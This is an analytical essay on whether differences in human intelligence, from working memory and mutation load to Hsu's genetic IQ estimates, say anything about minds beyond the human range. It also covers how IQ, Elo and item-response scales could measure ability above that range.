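Another reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* argued that a person has to model many parts of a complicated relationship at once to understand it, so a bigger notebook may not be enough. The usual reply is that people learn in stages. A student who understands averages can treat an average as a single chunk when learning about the spread of a set of numbers. Psychologists have found that people can relate only a few variables at once, but this limit may not restrict what they eventually understand if each variable can stand for something complicated.

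This reply works for any idea that can be broken into parts small enough to understand separately. The even-or-odd rule is one such idea, because someone can work out the answer for each half of the row and then combine the two. There may be ideas that can't be broken up this way. Nobody has produced one, but we shouldn't expect anyone to have if people can't grasp such ideas.

### Finite memories

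No physical mind is universal in the strict sense, because a universal machine needs unlimited memory. Suppose someone has to check whether every opening bracket in a long formula has a closing bracket. They have to remember how many brackets are still open, so if their memory is fixed, they will fail on a long enough formula. If they can write the number down and always get more paper, they can check a formula of any length. Egan's notebook is therefore necessary for the mind to be universal, not just a convenience.

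Deutsch replied to this kind of objection by pointing to the computer he was using to talk to Pinker. It had a finite memory and would eventually break down, but it was not running into those limits, so it behaved exactly as a universal machine would. The objection also applies to an amplified mind, since its memory would be finite too. If that mind had more storage than we do, Deutsch would say that we could build more for ourselves.

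Patel doubted that the speed and memory of human brains could be expanded as easily as Deutsch suggested. If he is right, people might be able to store everything an amplified mind knew in a library but not make much use of it, because they would still have to read it with the same brains.

### Where would universality begin?

If being a universal explainer is all or nothing, some people may not be one. Patel asked whether the village idiot could have created the theory of quantum computing. He pointed out that 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level in the National Adult Literacy Survey, which he described as being unable to do such things as find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. If these people could never explain quantum computing, then either they are not universal explainers or nobody is.

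Deutsch accepts that severe brain damage can leave a person without the ability, but he says that a problem affecting 24 percent of the population must be in the software, meaning that these people lack certain ideas and interests they could acquire in the right circumstances. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Deutsch's relatives had no wish to learn foreign languages, but they learned them quickly when they were forced to emigrate. He thinks someone who cannot read a driving licence is in a different culture from people who can, and would have to learn much more than a language to join theirs.

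The number of people affected is a poor argument. In many countries, more than a quarter of adults are short-sighted because of the shape of their eyes. The emigrants are not very strong evidence either, because nearly everyone learns to speak a language, but few people learn quantum physics even when they try.

Patel also cited a correlation of 0.8 between the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up in different families, which he said is about the same as the correlation between one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that some unknown factor might be responsible, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Parents might unknowingly respond to a trait the twins share. Patel replied that parents in different families would all have to be reacting to a trait that researchers had failed to identify. That is possible,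 but it fits poorly with Deutsch's demand that people explain their claims. His argument that software can be genetic too is stronger, because an inherited trait can still be changeable.

In Walker's discussion, Pinker agreed that genes may affect a trait indirectly. Clever children may, for example, spend more time in libraries and become cleverer as a result. We therefore cannot learn from twin studies whether teaching could close the gap between more and less clever people. The most direct test would be to teach less clever people for many years, with great skill and their full cooperation, and see whether there were ideas they still could not understand.

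Some of Deutsch's followers go further than his argument allows. According to *Universality and IQ*, a podcast episode about the dispute, Hall argues that universality makes everyone equally intelligent, in the sense that they have an equal capacity to learn. But two people who could eventually understand the same things may need very different amounts of time, just as Egan's two computers can run the same programs but one runs them much faster.

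A slow learner may also never master a subject, however long she studies. Suppose the subject consists of 1,500 steps, and a student learns ten a day but forgets 1 percent of what she knows each day. When she knows 1,000 steps, she forgets ten a day, as many as she learns, so she never gets any further. A student who learned at the same speed but forgot half as quickly could reach 2,000 steps before getting stuck, so she would finish, even though her memory differs from the first student's only in degree.

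Egan's notebook is meant to solve this problem by letting the first student look up whatever she has forgotten. It works as long as she can relearn the steps she needs faster than she forgets them. Some people presumably can't do this for some subjects, even with excellent notes. If so, the threshold for universality differs between subjects, and even the best human may be below it for a subject nobody has thought of yet. Deutsch would probably answer that better explanations make subjects shorter and easier to remember, which has often happened in the history of science.

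### Possible, but not in time

Deutsch agrees that time limits what people can do. His example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With ten cities there are 181,440 routes to compare. With thirty there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion every second would take roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe. Mathematicians solve problems of this size easily, using methods that avoid checking most of the routes. But any method would still take too long on large enough problems.

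Egan also makes an exception, saying that his old computer could do anything the new one could "apart from responding to external events in real time". For many purposes this exception is very large. The doctor who needs two hours to work through a list of pairs cannot help a patient who will die within one hour. Another of Egan's readers remarked that he could perhaps understand all of the physicist Edward Witten's thoughts given unlimited time, but that his time was quite limited.

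Deutsch replies that people could use the same technology to think faster. But the amplified minds could have a long head start, and slow brain tissue may hold people back, as Chalmers expects. Deutsch and Pinker have a better reason to doubt that speed would be decisive. Finding out whether a drug works takes a clinical trial, and the patients recover no sooner if the researchers think faster. An amplified mind might need fewer trials, but it would still have to wait for their results.

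### Which kinds of new regime are left?

Universality challenges the fourth premise of the extrapolation, the change of kind. If Deutsch is right, the in-principle reading of that premise is false. But that reading allows people any aids, so a lot depends on what counts as an aid. Egan thinks people need only patience and a notebook. Deutsch also allows faster hardware and replacement parts for the brain.

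Deutsch used these parts to answer the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggests that aliens may understand something beyond quantum mechanics because their brains are adapted to it. Deutsch says that any special part of a brain works by exchanging signals and chemicals with the rest, so a device that computed the same signals could do its job. We could therefore add whatever the aliens have. But a person who needs part of their brain enlarged or replaced before they can understand an idea has become an amplified mind. People who believe in a new kind of mind could agree that humans would understand more after such an operation. So Deutsch's argument refutes the in-principle reading only if ordinary brains with external aids are enough, which rests on his less certain claim about explanation.

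Everything Deutsch says could be true without refuting the in-practice reading. If a mind discovered in a week what would take humanity a million years, it would matter little to the people alive at the time that their descendants might eventually catch up.

Deutsch's view is also compatible with the threshold reading. He thinks the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, so he must believe that our ancestors crossed at least one threshold. He denies only that there is another one above us in what minds can understand, so there could still be thresholds in what they can do quickly or without aids. Someone who sees nine of the ten random bits at a glance can only guess whether the number of ones is even, but someone who sees all ten can always get it right. That threshold hardly matters to anyone who knows the rule and has a pencil, but it would matter much more in a problem where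 nobody knew the rule and the clue to it appeared only when ten things were seen together.

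## The case that human differences say little about what lies above them

People in the third group can agree that minds far better than ours are possible, but they doubt that we can learn much about them from how people differ. A brilliant doctor's brain may differ from a mediocre doctor's only in that less has gone wrong in it. In that case, comparing the two would teach us how brains fail, but very little about how to build a better one.

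### Broken rocket cars

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Their owner is also building a car herself, which is still slower than any of them. A crawling rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can mend in an afternoon because somebody has already designed a fast car. The owner still has to design hers, which might take two centuries. She therefore can't infer from the similarity between slow and fast rocket cars that her own car will be fast soon after it starts to crawl.

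Katja Grace wrote this for AI Impacts to argue against the idea that machines will cross the human range almost overnight. Her analogy works at least as well against extrapolating beyond that range. A mechanic who fixes every fault in the slow cars will get them all up to full speed, but will not have learned how to make a car go faster than its design allows.

In people, the broken fuel tanks may be harmful mutations. Every child's DNA has a few new copying errors, some of them harmful. Natural selection removes these slowly, because people who carry more of them have slightly fewer children on average. Suppose each child gets one new harmful mutation, and each harmful mutation a person carries reduces their expected number of children by 0.1 percent. Mutations will accumulate until selection removes them as fast as they arise, which happens when people carry an average of about 1,000 each.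 This number is called the mutation load. It will vary by chance from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 32. If many of the mutations affect the brain, this variation will cause differences in ability.

This calculation does not depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would differ just as much whether one small change could make them all much cleverer or no improvement were possible, so their differences are not evidence for either. AI Impacts adds that although breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, adding a random piece does not make it better.

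This weakens the third premise of the extrapolation, that the relation continues above the highest human levels. If ability depends on how many parts of the brain work properly, it will rise as more parts work properly and stop rising once they all do.

Grace mentions one exception. Differences among people would be informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. AI Impacts also says two discoveries would make it more confident about going beyond the human range. One is that human intelligence has been improving quickly because of new features in the brain's design, which would make such features seem fairly easy to find. The other is that people become much smarter when their brains spend more energy on thinking, which would suggest that simply scaling up a mind has large effects.

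A reader of Grace's post asked whether a single design might allow a wider range of intelligence than people show, so that computers could quickly become better copies of the same design. Grace replied that the best existing AI is by definition the best anyone has built. It would be strange if engineers had an excellent design but only broken copies of it.

This is a good answer about machines, but the reader's question is harder to dismiss for people. If the average person carries 1,000 harmful mutations, even someone luckier than 999 people in 1,000 will carry about 900. Nobody has ever seen a person with none, and such a person might be much more intelligent than anyone else. So if mutations explain most human differences in intelligence, there may be a lot of room above the most intelligent human, even without changing the basic design of the brain.

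### The cost of having more

Mutations might explain why people fall short of the design, but not why the design includes such a small working memory. If holding more facts in mind is useful, and a small genetic change could make it possible, there has been plenty of time for that change to evolve. Some psychologists answer that the drawbacks of the extra capacity would have outweighed its benefits. They compare working memory to the human pelvis, whose width evolved as a compromise because a wider one would make childbirth safer but walking less efficient.

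Increasing a capacity can even make someone worse at the task it is meant for. Suppose a woman has to name as many animals as she can, and starts with pets. She thinks of eight in the first ten seconds, four in the next ten, then two, then one. Switching to a new category, such as farm animals, takes her twenty seconds. If she always switches after ten seconds, she averages 2.7 animals per ten seconds. She averages 3 if she switches after twenty seconds, 2.8 after thirty, and 2.5 after forty. A drug that helped her concentrate on each category for longer would raise her score up to a point and then lower it.

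Stimulants such as modafinil and amphetamines seem to work this way. They tend to help people who do poorly without them, but often do little for people who already do well, and sometimes make them do worse.

Being better at one thing can also make a person worse at another. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he could not remember faces, because he noticed every change of expression and each one made the face look different. People with large working memories often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore.

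These tradeoffs are a reason to doubt that anyone can enlarge one capacity in a human brain without changing anything else, as the second premise requires. They are a weaker reason for doubt about machines, because engineers do not have to meet a brain's energy needs or keep a head small enough for birth. A machine that named animals would still have to decide when to leave a category, but it might switch instantly or search several categories at once. Shereshevskii is also only one man, and his gift was for storing things permanently, which differs from relating many of them at once.

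Engineers may still find that each improvement takes more work than the last. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that a single obstacle can limit overall progress. If one-tenth of a program cannot be sped up, the program will never run more than ten times as fast, however much engineers speed up the rest. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at most linear gains in performance. He concludes that nobody has given good reasons to expect intelligence to keep growing by many orders of magnitude.

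The survey result depends on how performance is measured. In chess, a steady rise in Elo rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad also accepts that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. His argument is mainly about how fast and for how long machines could improve themselves, whereas a doctor would need only a tenfold gain in one capacity to hold forty facts in mind.

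### What geneticists have found

If harmful mutations are the main reason people differ in intelligence, people with high scores should carry fewer of them. About half of the variation in intelligence within a population is associated with genetic differences, a share called heritability. Part of that share comes from common variants, which many people carry, and part from rare ones.

Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals*, found 205 regions of the genome where common variants are associated with slightly higher or lower intelligence test scores. *Identification of novel proteins associated with intelligence* reports that the variants identified so far account for 20 percent of the heritability. That is about a tenth of the total variation in intelligence among people.

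The variants themselves may account for even less than that tenth. Parents who carry variants that go with high scores may also have more books at home, so some of the apparent effect of a child's genes may be an effect of the home. Comparing siblings avoids most of this problem, because they grow up together and each inherits a random mix of their parents' variants. Genetic scores for intelligence tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

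Common variants do not fit the mutation argument very well. Selection should keep a clearly harmful variant rare, so a common variant that lowers test scores must either do very little harm or have some benefit elsewhere. The argument from trade-offs would lead us to expect the second.

In *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*, Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015) compared 1,409 people who had scored extraordinarily well on college admission tests at age 12 with 3,253 people from the general population. They looked at genetic variants that change the proteins a cell makes. No single variant had a reliable effect. But of the rare variants that showed some sign of an effect, fewer than expected by chance were more common in the high scorers. Spain and colleagues take this as a sign that rare variants more often harm intelligence than help it.

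The result is suggestive, but not all other studies support it. Spain and colleagues mention several that found no connection between rare variants and intelligence, and a small pilot study that found more rare variants in people with higher IQs.

The effect of mutations is much clearer at the low end of the range. Siblings of people with mild intellectual disability have an average IQ of about 85, which suggests that the family shares many of the causes. But siblings of people with severe disability average close to 100. Many severe cases are due to new mutations that siblings do not share, and a single mutation can severely impair a brain that would otherwise have been ordinary.

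High intelligence seems to have much the same causes as ordinary differences in intelligence, unlike severe disability caused by rare mutations. *Thinking positively* (Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2015) uses the results of 3 million men from Sweden, which for decades tested nearly all its young men for military service. The top 5 percent, who had IQs above about 125, averaged 1.98 standard deviations above the mean, and their brothers averaged 0.81 above it. The brothers should have been close to average if high ability came from something as rare and individual as the mutations behind severe disability. Fraternal twins of top scorers averaged 0.95 above the mean, and identical twins 1.39.

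They also tested the psychologist David Lykken's idea that genius might come from genes that have their effect only in a particular combination. If he was right, identical twins should be more than twice as similar as fraternal twins, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins rarely share a complicated one. In the Swedish sample, the correlations were 0.80 for identical twins and 0.51 for fraternal twins, so there was no sign of this.

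The sample was very large, but only 185 pairs of identical twins included a top scorer. Shakeshaft and colleagues warn that a study with too few cases tends to find no difference between the top and the rest, whether or not there is one. Someone at the bottom of the top 5 percent is also a long way from genius. They calculate that a country would need 80 million people to supply 200 pairs of twins above the level that Francis Galton, a Victorian pioneer of research on heredity, called "eminent".

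*A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018) compared DNA from unrelated people, 1,238 of them in the top 0.03 percent for intelligence and 8,172 others. The genetic correlation between being in the top group and having a higher IQ in the general population was 0.86. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same variants affect both, in the same proportions.

The study gives the top group an average IQ of about 170, which exaggerates how extreme the group was. On a scale based on rank, the top 0.03 percent begins at about 151, and only about one person in 650,000 reaches 170. The group still includes some of the most able people geneticists have studied together, and most of the genetic differences that set them apart also separate slightly clever people from slightly dull ones.

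This supports Grace's argument, because the most able people do not appear to think by a different mechanism from everyone else. But it also supports her opponents. If ability comes from many small genetic effects, and the same effects operate throughout the human range, someone might be able to combine more of the favourable variants in one person than have ever occurred together by chance.

### An IQ of 1,000

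In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu calculates how far this could go. He assumes that intelligence depends on a large number of genetic variants, N, whose effects add up. In the simplest version, the variants all have equal effects and each person has an even chance of carrying the favourable form of each one. An average person then carries N/2 favourable forms, with a standard deviation of √N/2. Someone who carried all N would have N/2 more than average, which is √N standard deviations above the mean.

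Hsu estimates that N is about 10,000, which gives 100 standard deviations. At 15 IQ points each, this is an IQ of about 1,600. His Nautilus article *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* gives a more cautious figure of around 1,000, "if the scale were to continue to have meaning". Such a person would never arise by chance, because the odds against it have more than 3,000 digits. A bell curve predicts that the highest IQ among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be less than seven standard deviations above the mean.

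The estimate of N is shaky. Hsu compared pairs of people and counted the places where their DNA differed. Pairs whose scores were one standard deviation further apart had about 40 more differences. But any two people in the sample differed in about 261,000 places, give or take 1,500. Even after averaging, the random error was between 50 and 100, which is larger than the effect he was trying to measure. Hsu accepts this, and treats 10,000 mainly as a rough upper limit. The result depends only on the square root of N, so an error in N has a smaller proportional effect on it. With 1,000 variants, the ideal person would still be 32 standard deviations above the mean.

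How common the favourable forms are matters more. Hsu's own data suggest that the less common form of a variant usually lowers ability. In an example he gives, people have a 10 percent chance of carrying the harmful form of each of 10,000 variants, so the average person carries 1,000 harmful forms, with a standard deviation of 30. A person with none would be about 33 standard deviations above the mean, a third of the distance in the simplest version. If the chance were 1 percent, the average person would carry 100 harmful forms, and someone with none would be about 10 standard deviations above the mean.

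This second version is very close to the mutation argument. Hsu's ideal person is the rocket car with nothing broken. Hsu and Grace could agree on all the facts about people and still disagree about what follows, because Hsu asks how good a human could be, while Grace asks how hard it is to build something better than the best design we know.

### Do the effects keep adding up?

Hsu has good evidence that the effects of genetic variants roughly add up among people who exist. The more DNA two relatives share, the more similar they are, and the relation is close to a straight line. But nearly everyone in such studies is within a few standard deviations of the mean, and a relation that curves over a wider range can look straight within that one.

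Suppose that someone whose genetic variants add up to z standard deviations above average has an actual ability of z − 0.01z². At z = 3 this gives 2.91, a shortfall of just over one IQ point, which would be very hard for any study to detect. At z = 50 it gives 25, the highest ability anyone could reach. At z = 100, where a person has every favourable variant, it gives zero, which is average ability. The formula is invented, but data from ordinary people could hardly rule it out.

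Hsu explains why the effects of gene variants add up even though genes interact in complicated ways. If one person in ten carries a certain rare variant and one in ten carries another, only one in a hundred carries both, so most of the difference between two people comes from variants acting separately. Adding up the separate effects therefore predicts differences among people well, but these predictions are hardly affected by how rare variants interact when they occur together.

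If the rare variants are the harmful ones, the problem is less serious. The ideal genome would then consist of common variants, and most people already carry any two of them together without trouble. But researchers measure the effect of each harmful variant in people who carry many others. It might do less damage in a person with few, just as the lack of a spare tyre matters only to a driver with a puncture. Removing the first hundred harmful variants might then help much more than removing the last hundred.

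Plant and animal breeders have gone much further than any study of people. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow on an experiment that began in the late nineteenth century, in which breeders selected maize for high or low oil content. After more than 100 generations, the difference between the high and low strains was about 32 times the original standard deviation, and selection was still working. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. According to the Nautilus article, broiler chickens, raised for meat, have more than quadrupled in size since 1957.

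These results are the best reply to the worry about curves, because they show that a trait that depends on many genes can go far beyond the range of the original population, to levels no wild plant or bird ever reached. The gains in maize continued past the three or four standard deviations at which a sceptic in 1900, looking only at ordinary maize, might have expected them to run out.

But the breeders worked one generation at a time, measuring the oil and breeding from the plants that had the most. If some combination of variants worked badly, the plants that carried it left no descendants. Nobody could breed people this way, and an engineer who used a computer to write a genome with every favourable variant would have no such check. The 32 standard deviations are also the distance between two strains that breeders pushed in opposite directions, so neither strain moved that far from where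 it started. Hens already lay nearly every day, so they cannot keep doubling their output. Fast-growing broilers are prone to lameness and heart failure, and a larger brain might bring similar trade-offs.

It is harder to say whether thinking resembles oil content. Maize plants already made oil, and breeding increased the amount. Breeders could also measure the oil in any plant, however much it contained, but there is no similar way to measure an ability that no person has ever had.

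### Choosing among embryos

Editing thousands of variants is far beyond what anyone can do now, and Hsu expects a more modest method to arrive first. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos. A clinic could test the embryos' DNA and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. In Nautilus, Hsu suggests that choosing among about ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by 15 points or more.

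That seems too high, even with perfect knowledge of which variants matter. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, and the genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the population, the genetic differences among a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, so the gain would be about 11.5 points. For a gain of 15, genes would have to account for about 84 percent of the variance in IQ.

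Nobody has perfect knowledge, but with a genetic score that predicts a tenth of the differences among people, the same calculation gives an average gain of about 5 points. If the score predicts only half as much among siblings, the average gain falls to between 3 and 4 points. A particular couple might easily choose an embryo that would grow into a less able child than the one they would otherwise have had.

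Each additional embryo would help less, because most embryos from the same two parents are fairly similar and exceptional ones are rare. With perfect knowledge, choosing the best of 100 embryos would gain about 19 IQ points, and choosing the best of 1,000 about 24, so going from ten embryos to 1,000 would only about double the gain.

A child of average parents who gained 24 points this way would still be well inside the human range. To get beyond it, people would have to repeat the selection for many generations, as the maize breeders did, or edit DNA directly. Editing requires more knowledge than selection does. A variant can predict high intelligence only because it usually sits next to another variant that has the actual effect, and changing the first variant would then achieve nothing.

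Embryo selection would at least test whether these variants are causes, because parents could compare the predictions with their children's actual abilities. It could not test whether a larger working memory makes a mind more capable. The scores are based on people's results on whole sets of tests, which a variant might improve through working memory, attention, speed or general health.

### Where the three positions divide

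Four disagreements separate people who expect a new kind of mind, people who think we already have the only kind, and people who doubt that human differences are good evidence.

One question is whether any scale of intelligence continues above the best human. Hsu assumes one when he speaks of an IQ of 1,000, but IQ scores rank people relative to one another. In the broken-machine picture, psychologists' existing scale may largely measure how well a human brain is working, and it would end where every part works. Chalmers avoids the problem by choosing programming ability, which engineers could measure in machines.

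They also disagree about whether working memory, planning and self-monitoring cause achievement. Sotala's explanation of good forecasting holds only if working memory is a cause. But if a low mutation load improves both memory and reasoning, enlarging a machine's memory might do much less than the human correlations suggest.

The maize experiment is a reason to think the gains can continue for a long way, at least in living things and with many generations of trial and error. Trade-offs and Thorstad's examples are reasons to expect the gains to shrink. How far they continue may differ between capacities, and a machine may get more out of a given capacity than a brain can.

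The last disagreement is about whether enough extra capacity would produce a different kind of mind. Deutsch could accept every step of Hsu's calculation and still deny that it would. Hsu expects his ideal person to be "qualitatively" more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, with nearly perfect recall, very fast calculation, several trains of thought at once, and the ability to picture shapes in more than three dimensions. Deutsch would regard most of that as speed and memory. Picturing higher-dimensional shapes is a more interesting case because nobody can do it now, but mathematicians have used equations to prove things about such shapes for well over a century.

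## What test scores can say about ability above the human range

Hsu said his figure of around 1,000 for IQ would hold only if the scale kept its meaning that far up. It does not, because of how psychologists calculate IQ. Other scales continue past the most able person, but they leave open much of what people want to know about a mind at that level.

### Why nobody could have an IQ of 300

An IQ test gives a raw score, such as 52 right answers out of 60. The psychologist converts this to an IQ by working out what share of the reference population scored lower and finding the matching place on a bell curve. Someone who scores higher than 84 percent of people gets 115, and someone who scores higher than 97.7 percent gets 130. The top place among the world's roughly eight billion people is about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of about 195. If the person in that place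 became able to solve far harder problems, her IQ would still be about 195 because her rank would not change.

An IQ of 300 would be 13.3 standard deviations above the mean, a score that about one person in 10⁴⁰ would reach. There will never be that many people, so the number does not correspond to any performance anyone could observe. Nobody can name a problem that a person with an IQ of 300 would solve and a person with an IQ of 250 would not. Real tests reach their limit at much lower scores. If a publisher tries out a new test on 2,000 people, the best of them would score about 149, and any higher score relies on the assumption that scores still follow the bell curve.

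Early psychologists scored children differently, dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. A score of 300 does have a meaning under this method, since a six-year-old would earn it by doing as well as an average eighteen-year-old, but many eighteen-year-olds reach that level. The method also fails for adults, because average scores stop rising with age. A forty-year-old would need to match an average eighty-year-old to get an IQ of 200, yet the average eighty-year-old scores no higher than the average forty-year-old.

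In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the kinds of comparison they support. An ordinal scale only puts things in order. The Mohs scale of hardness is ordinal because it ranks minerals by which ones they can scratch. Diamond has 10, corundum 9 and topaz 8, but the gap in hardness between diamond and corundum is several times the gap between corundum and topaz. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps are equal amounts. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that 20 metres is twice 10 metres. Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

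IQ test results only put people in order. The even spacing of the scores, which makes IQ look like an interval scale, comes from the bell curve that psychologists chose.

Some parts of an IQ test do have natural units. A psychologist can count how many digits someone can repeat backwards or how many words they know, and can measure their reaction time in milliseconds. These measures are more like the oil content of Hsu's maize, and they still work beyond the human range. If the second doctor can repeat forty digits backwards, her score is forty. It's therefore easier to say that someone has ten times the best human working memory than that they are ten times as intelligent. The extrapolation depends on both kinds of claim, because it starts from a capacity and ends with what that capacity achieves.

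### Putting people and questions on one scale

Test designers can avoid ranking people by using item response theory, a statistical model that places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which applies the theory to AI systems, gives the usual definition of difficulty. A question's difficulty is the level of ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering it correctly. In the simplest version of the model,

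chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Suppose the best human solver gets a type of question right 12 percent of the time, and a machine gets it right 88 percent of the time. The person's ability is then two units below the difficulty of the questions and the machine's is two units above it, so the machine is four units above the best person. Unlike an IQ of 300, this result can be checked by giving both of them harder questions. If the scale is sound, the person should get questions one unit harder right 5 percent of the time, and the machine 73 percent. If the machine gets only 30 percent right, something is wrong with the scale.

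The scale can be extended upward as long as there are solvers who link one level to the next. A person who fails all of a thousand questions is probably at least about six units below them, but we can't tell from her results how much more. To measure the gap, we need a solver that gets some of those questions right and some of the questions at her level wrong. Solvers at the two ends of a chain of such links never need to attempt the same question.

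All this depends on two assumptions stated in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). The first is that one underlying trait accounts for most of the results. The second is that, at a given level of ability, getting one question right doesn't make the next one easier. The first assumption is reasonable for a set of similar logic puzzles, but it is a much stronger assumption when applied to everything a mind can do.

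### Elo ratings above the champion

Elo ratings are the best-known scale of this type, with opponents in place of questions. The ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's is 10 raised to the power of the rating difference divided by 400. If a world champion is rated 2800 and a program is rated 3600 on the same scale, the ratio is 10², or 100 to 1, so the program should score about 99 points in a 100-game match against the champion.

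Hardly anyone would organise that match, and it would not measure the program very precisely, because a few draws more or less would change the result a lot. A score of 98 would imply a lead of 676 points, and a score of 99.5 a lead of 920. It is more practical for the program to play a second program rated 3200, which in turn plays the champion. The first program is a ten-to-one favourite over the second, and the second is a ten-to-one favourite over the champion, so the first program's odds against the champion are a hundred to one.

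However, the multiplication is an assumption. A program's style might give it a larger advantage over other programs than over people. Most published ratings for chess programs come from games between programs and are not directly comparable with human ratings. For most players, the International Chess Federation counts any rating difference above 400 as 400.

Chess also limits how far greater intelligence can raise a player's rating. White has an advantage from moving first, and a very strong program might force a draw with White against any opponent. Such a program would score at least 25 percent against a perfect player, even if it lost every game with Black. By the Elo formula, the perfect player's rating could then be at most 191 points higher than the program's. The remaining differences in skill would only appear if the players started from a position that already favoured one side.

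Other tasks have ceilings too. If the doctor with the written list already gets 97 percent of diagnoses right, the doctor who holds forty facts in mind can improve on that by at most three percentage points, however able she is. So when gains shrink near the top of a test, the scores alone do not show whether the extra ability has stopped helping or the task leaves little room for improvement.

### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

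Elo differences predict results, but they do not determine how much better one player is than another. Suppose four players have ratings of 2000, 2400, 2800 and 3200. Someone could instead give them strengths of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and predict each player's share of the points in a game by dividing that player's strength by the sum of both players' strengths. Both systems make the same predictions for every game, but the gaps between successive players are all 400 in the first and 9, 90 and 900 in the second.

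*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem for every common measure of ability. If your chance of beating me on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 percent and then to 88 percent, the two increases are equal on the scale used in item response theory, but this does not show that you gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time.

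The choice of scale affects how people describe progress in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that the best AI systems had been rising along a straight line on a scale similar to those of item response theory. It also compared this scale with the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete in half of its attempts. Each extra unit on the scale corresponded to tasks about forty times as long. The same progress is therefore a straight line on one graph and an exponential curve on the other. The forum post calls the two graphs essentially the same picture, and concludes that neither vertical axis measures capability itself.

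This problem especially affects the threshold reading, which concerns how abruptly the gains arrive. Relabelling the axis can turn a curve that rises sharply on one scale into a straight line. Someone who expects an abrupt change therefore has to name the problems that the mind will suddenly be able to solve, because the shape of a graph is not enough to support the claim.

### Who writes the questions?

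A scale can only measure ability up to the level of its hardest questions, and people write most of them. But people can set some questions that they could not answer themselves. Anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers and ask for the factors, and anyone can build longer logic puzzles by adding more rules. Forecasting questions need no expert to mark them, because the outcome eventually becomes known. A chess test can be made harder by using a stronger opponent.

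Test designers can also make an ordinary problem harder to solve in the time allowed. They might give people thirty seconds for a problem that takes a very clever person thirty minutes, or remove information until solvers have to guess and try again. A mind that does well on the thirty-second version is certainly beyond the human range, but the test only shows that it is fast. Long puzzles have the same drawback, since a person with enough patience and paper could solve them. Such tests could show that a mind satisfies the in-practice reading.

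The in-principle reading is harder to test this way. If no human could ever grasp an idea, nobody could mark an answer that required understanding it. Examiners could check the consequences, for instance by building a machine the mind had designed and seeing whether it worked. A working machine would show that the mind knew something useful, but not that people could never understand why the design worked.

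The top of any such scale is also its least certain part. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few systems had done well on them. If every system scores close to zero on a test, it is hard to tell whether the test is slightly or far too difficult for them.

### Scales meant for people and machines alike

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to avoid ranking by describing what each question demands. They wrote guides for scoring a question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and recognising what one does and does not know. A question scores 0 on a scale if it makes no demand of that kind and 5 or more if the demand is very high. In one of their examples, a question asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne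 moved while Sally was away. This question may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but requires no arithmetic.

An AI model scored the demands of 16,108 questions, after a check that it mostly agreed with five human raters. A test-taker's ability on each scale is the question level at which it succeeds half the time. Because these scores are not ranks, adding a new AI system to the comparison does not change the other scores. The scales are meant to be ratio scales, so a question at level 6 should demand twice as much as one at level 3.

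The spacing between levels still depends on how many people can answer the questions. Zhou and colleagues place a question at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who can answer it, and at level 5 if this takes 100,000 people. About three people in 100,000 can therefore answer a level 5 question, or roughly 240,000 people in the world. At level 10, only two or three people could. The scales have no formal upper limit, but above level 10 or so the world has too few people to apply the definition, as happens with IQ at 195. Someone would then have to define level 12 by the properties of the questions themselves.

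Working memory isn't one of the scales, and Zhou and colleagues think the concept is of little use for understanding AI systems. Their closest scale is probably "volume", which depends on how long a competent person would need to read and complete the task. They count it as extraneous to the main abilities, because ten easy additions take longer than one but don't require better arithmetic. On this view, a mind that can get through a great deal at once hasn't shown that it can do anything harder. That is a good reason not to assume that a larger memory will bring a change of kind, but it doesn't apply to problems like the ten random bits, where the parts are useless unless someone considers them all.

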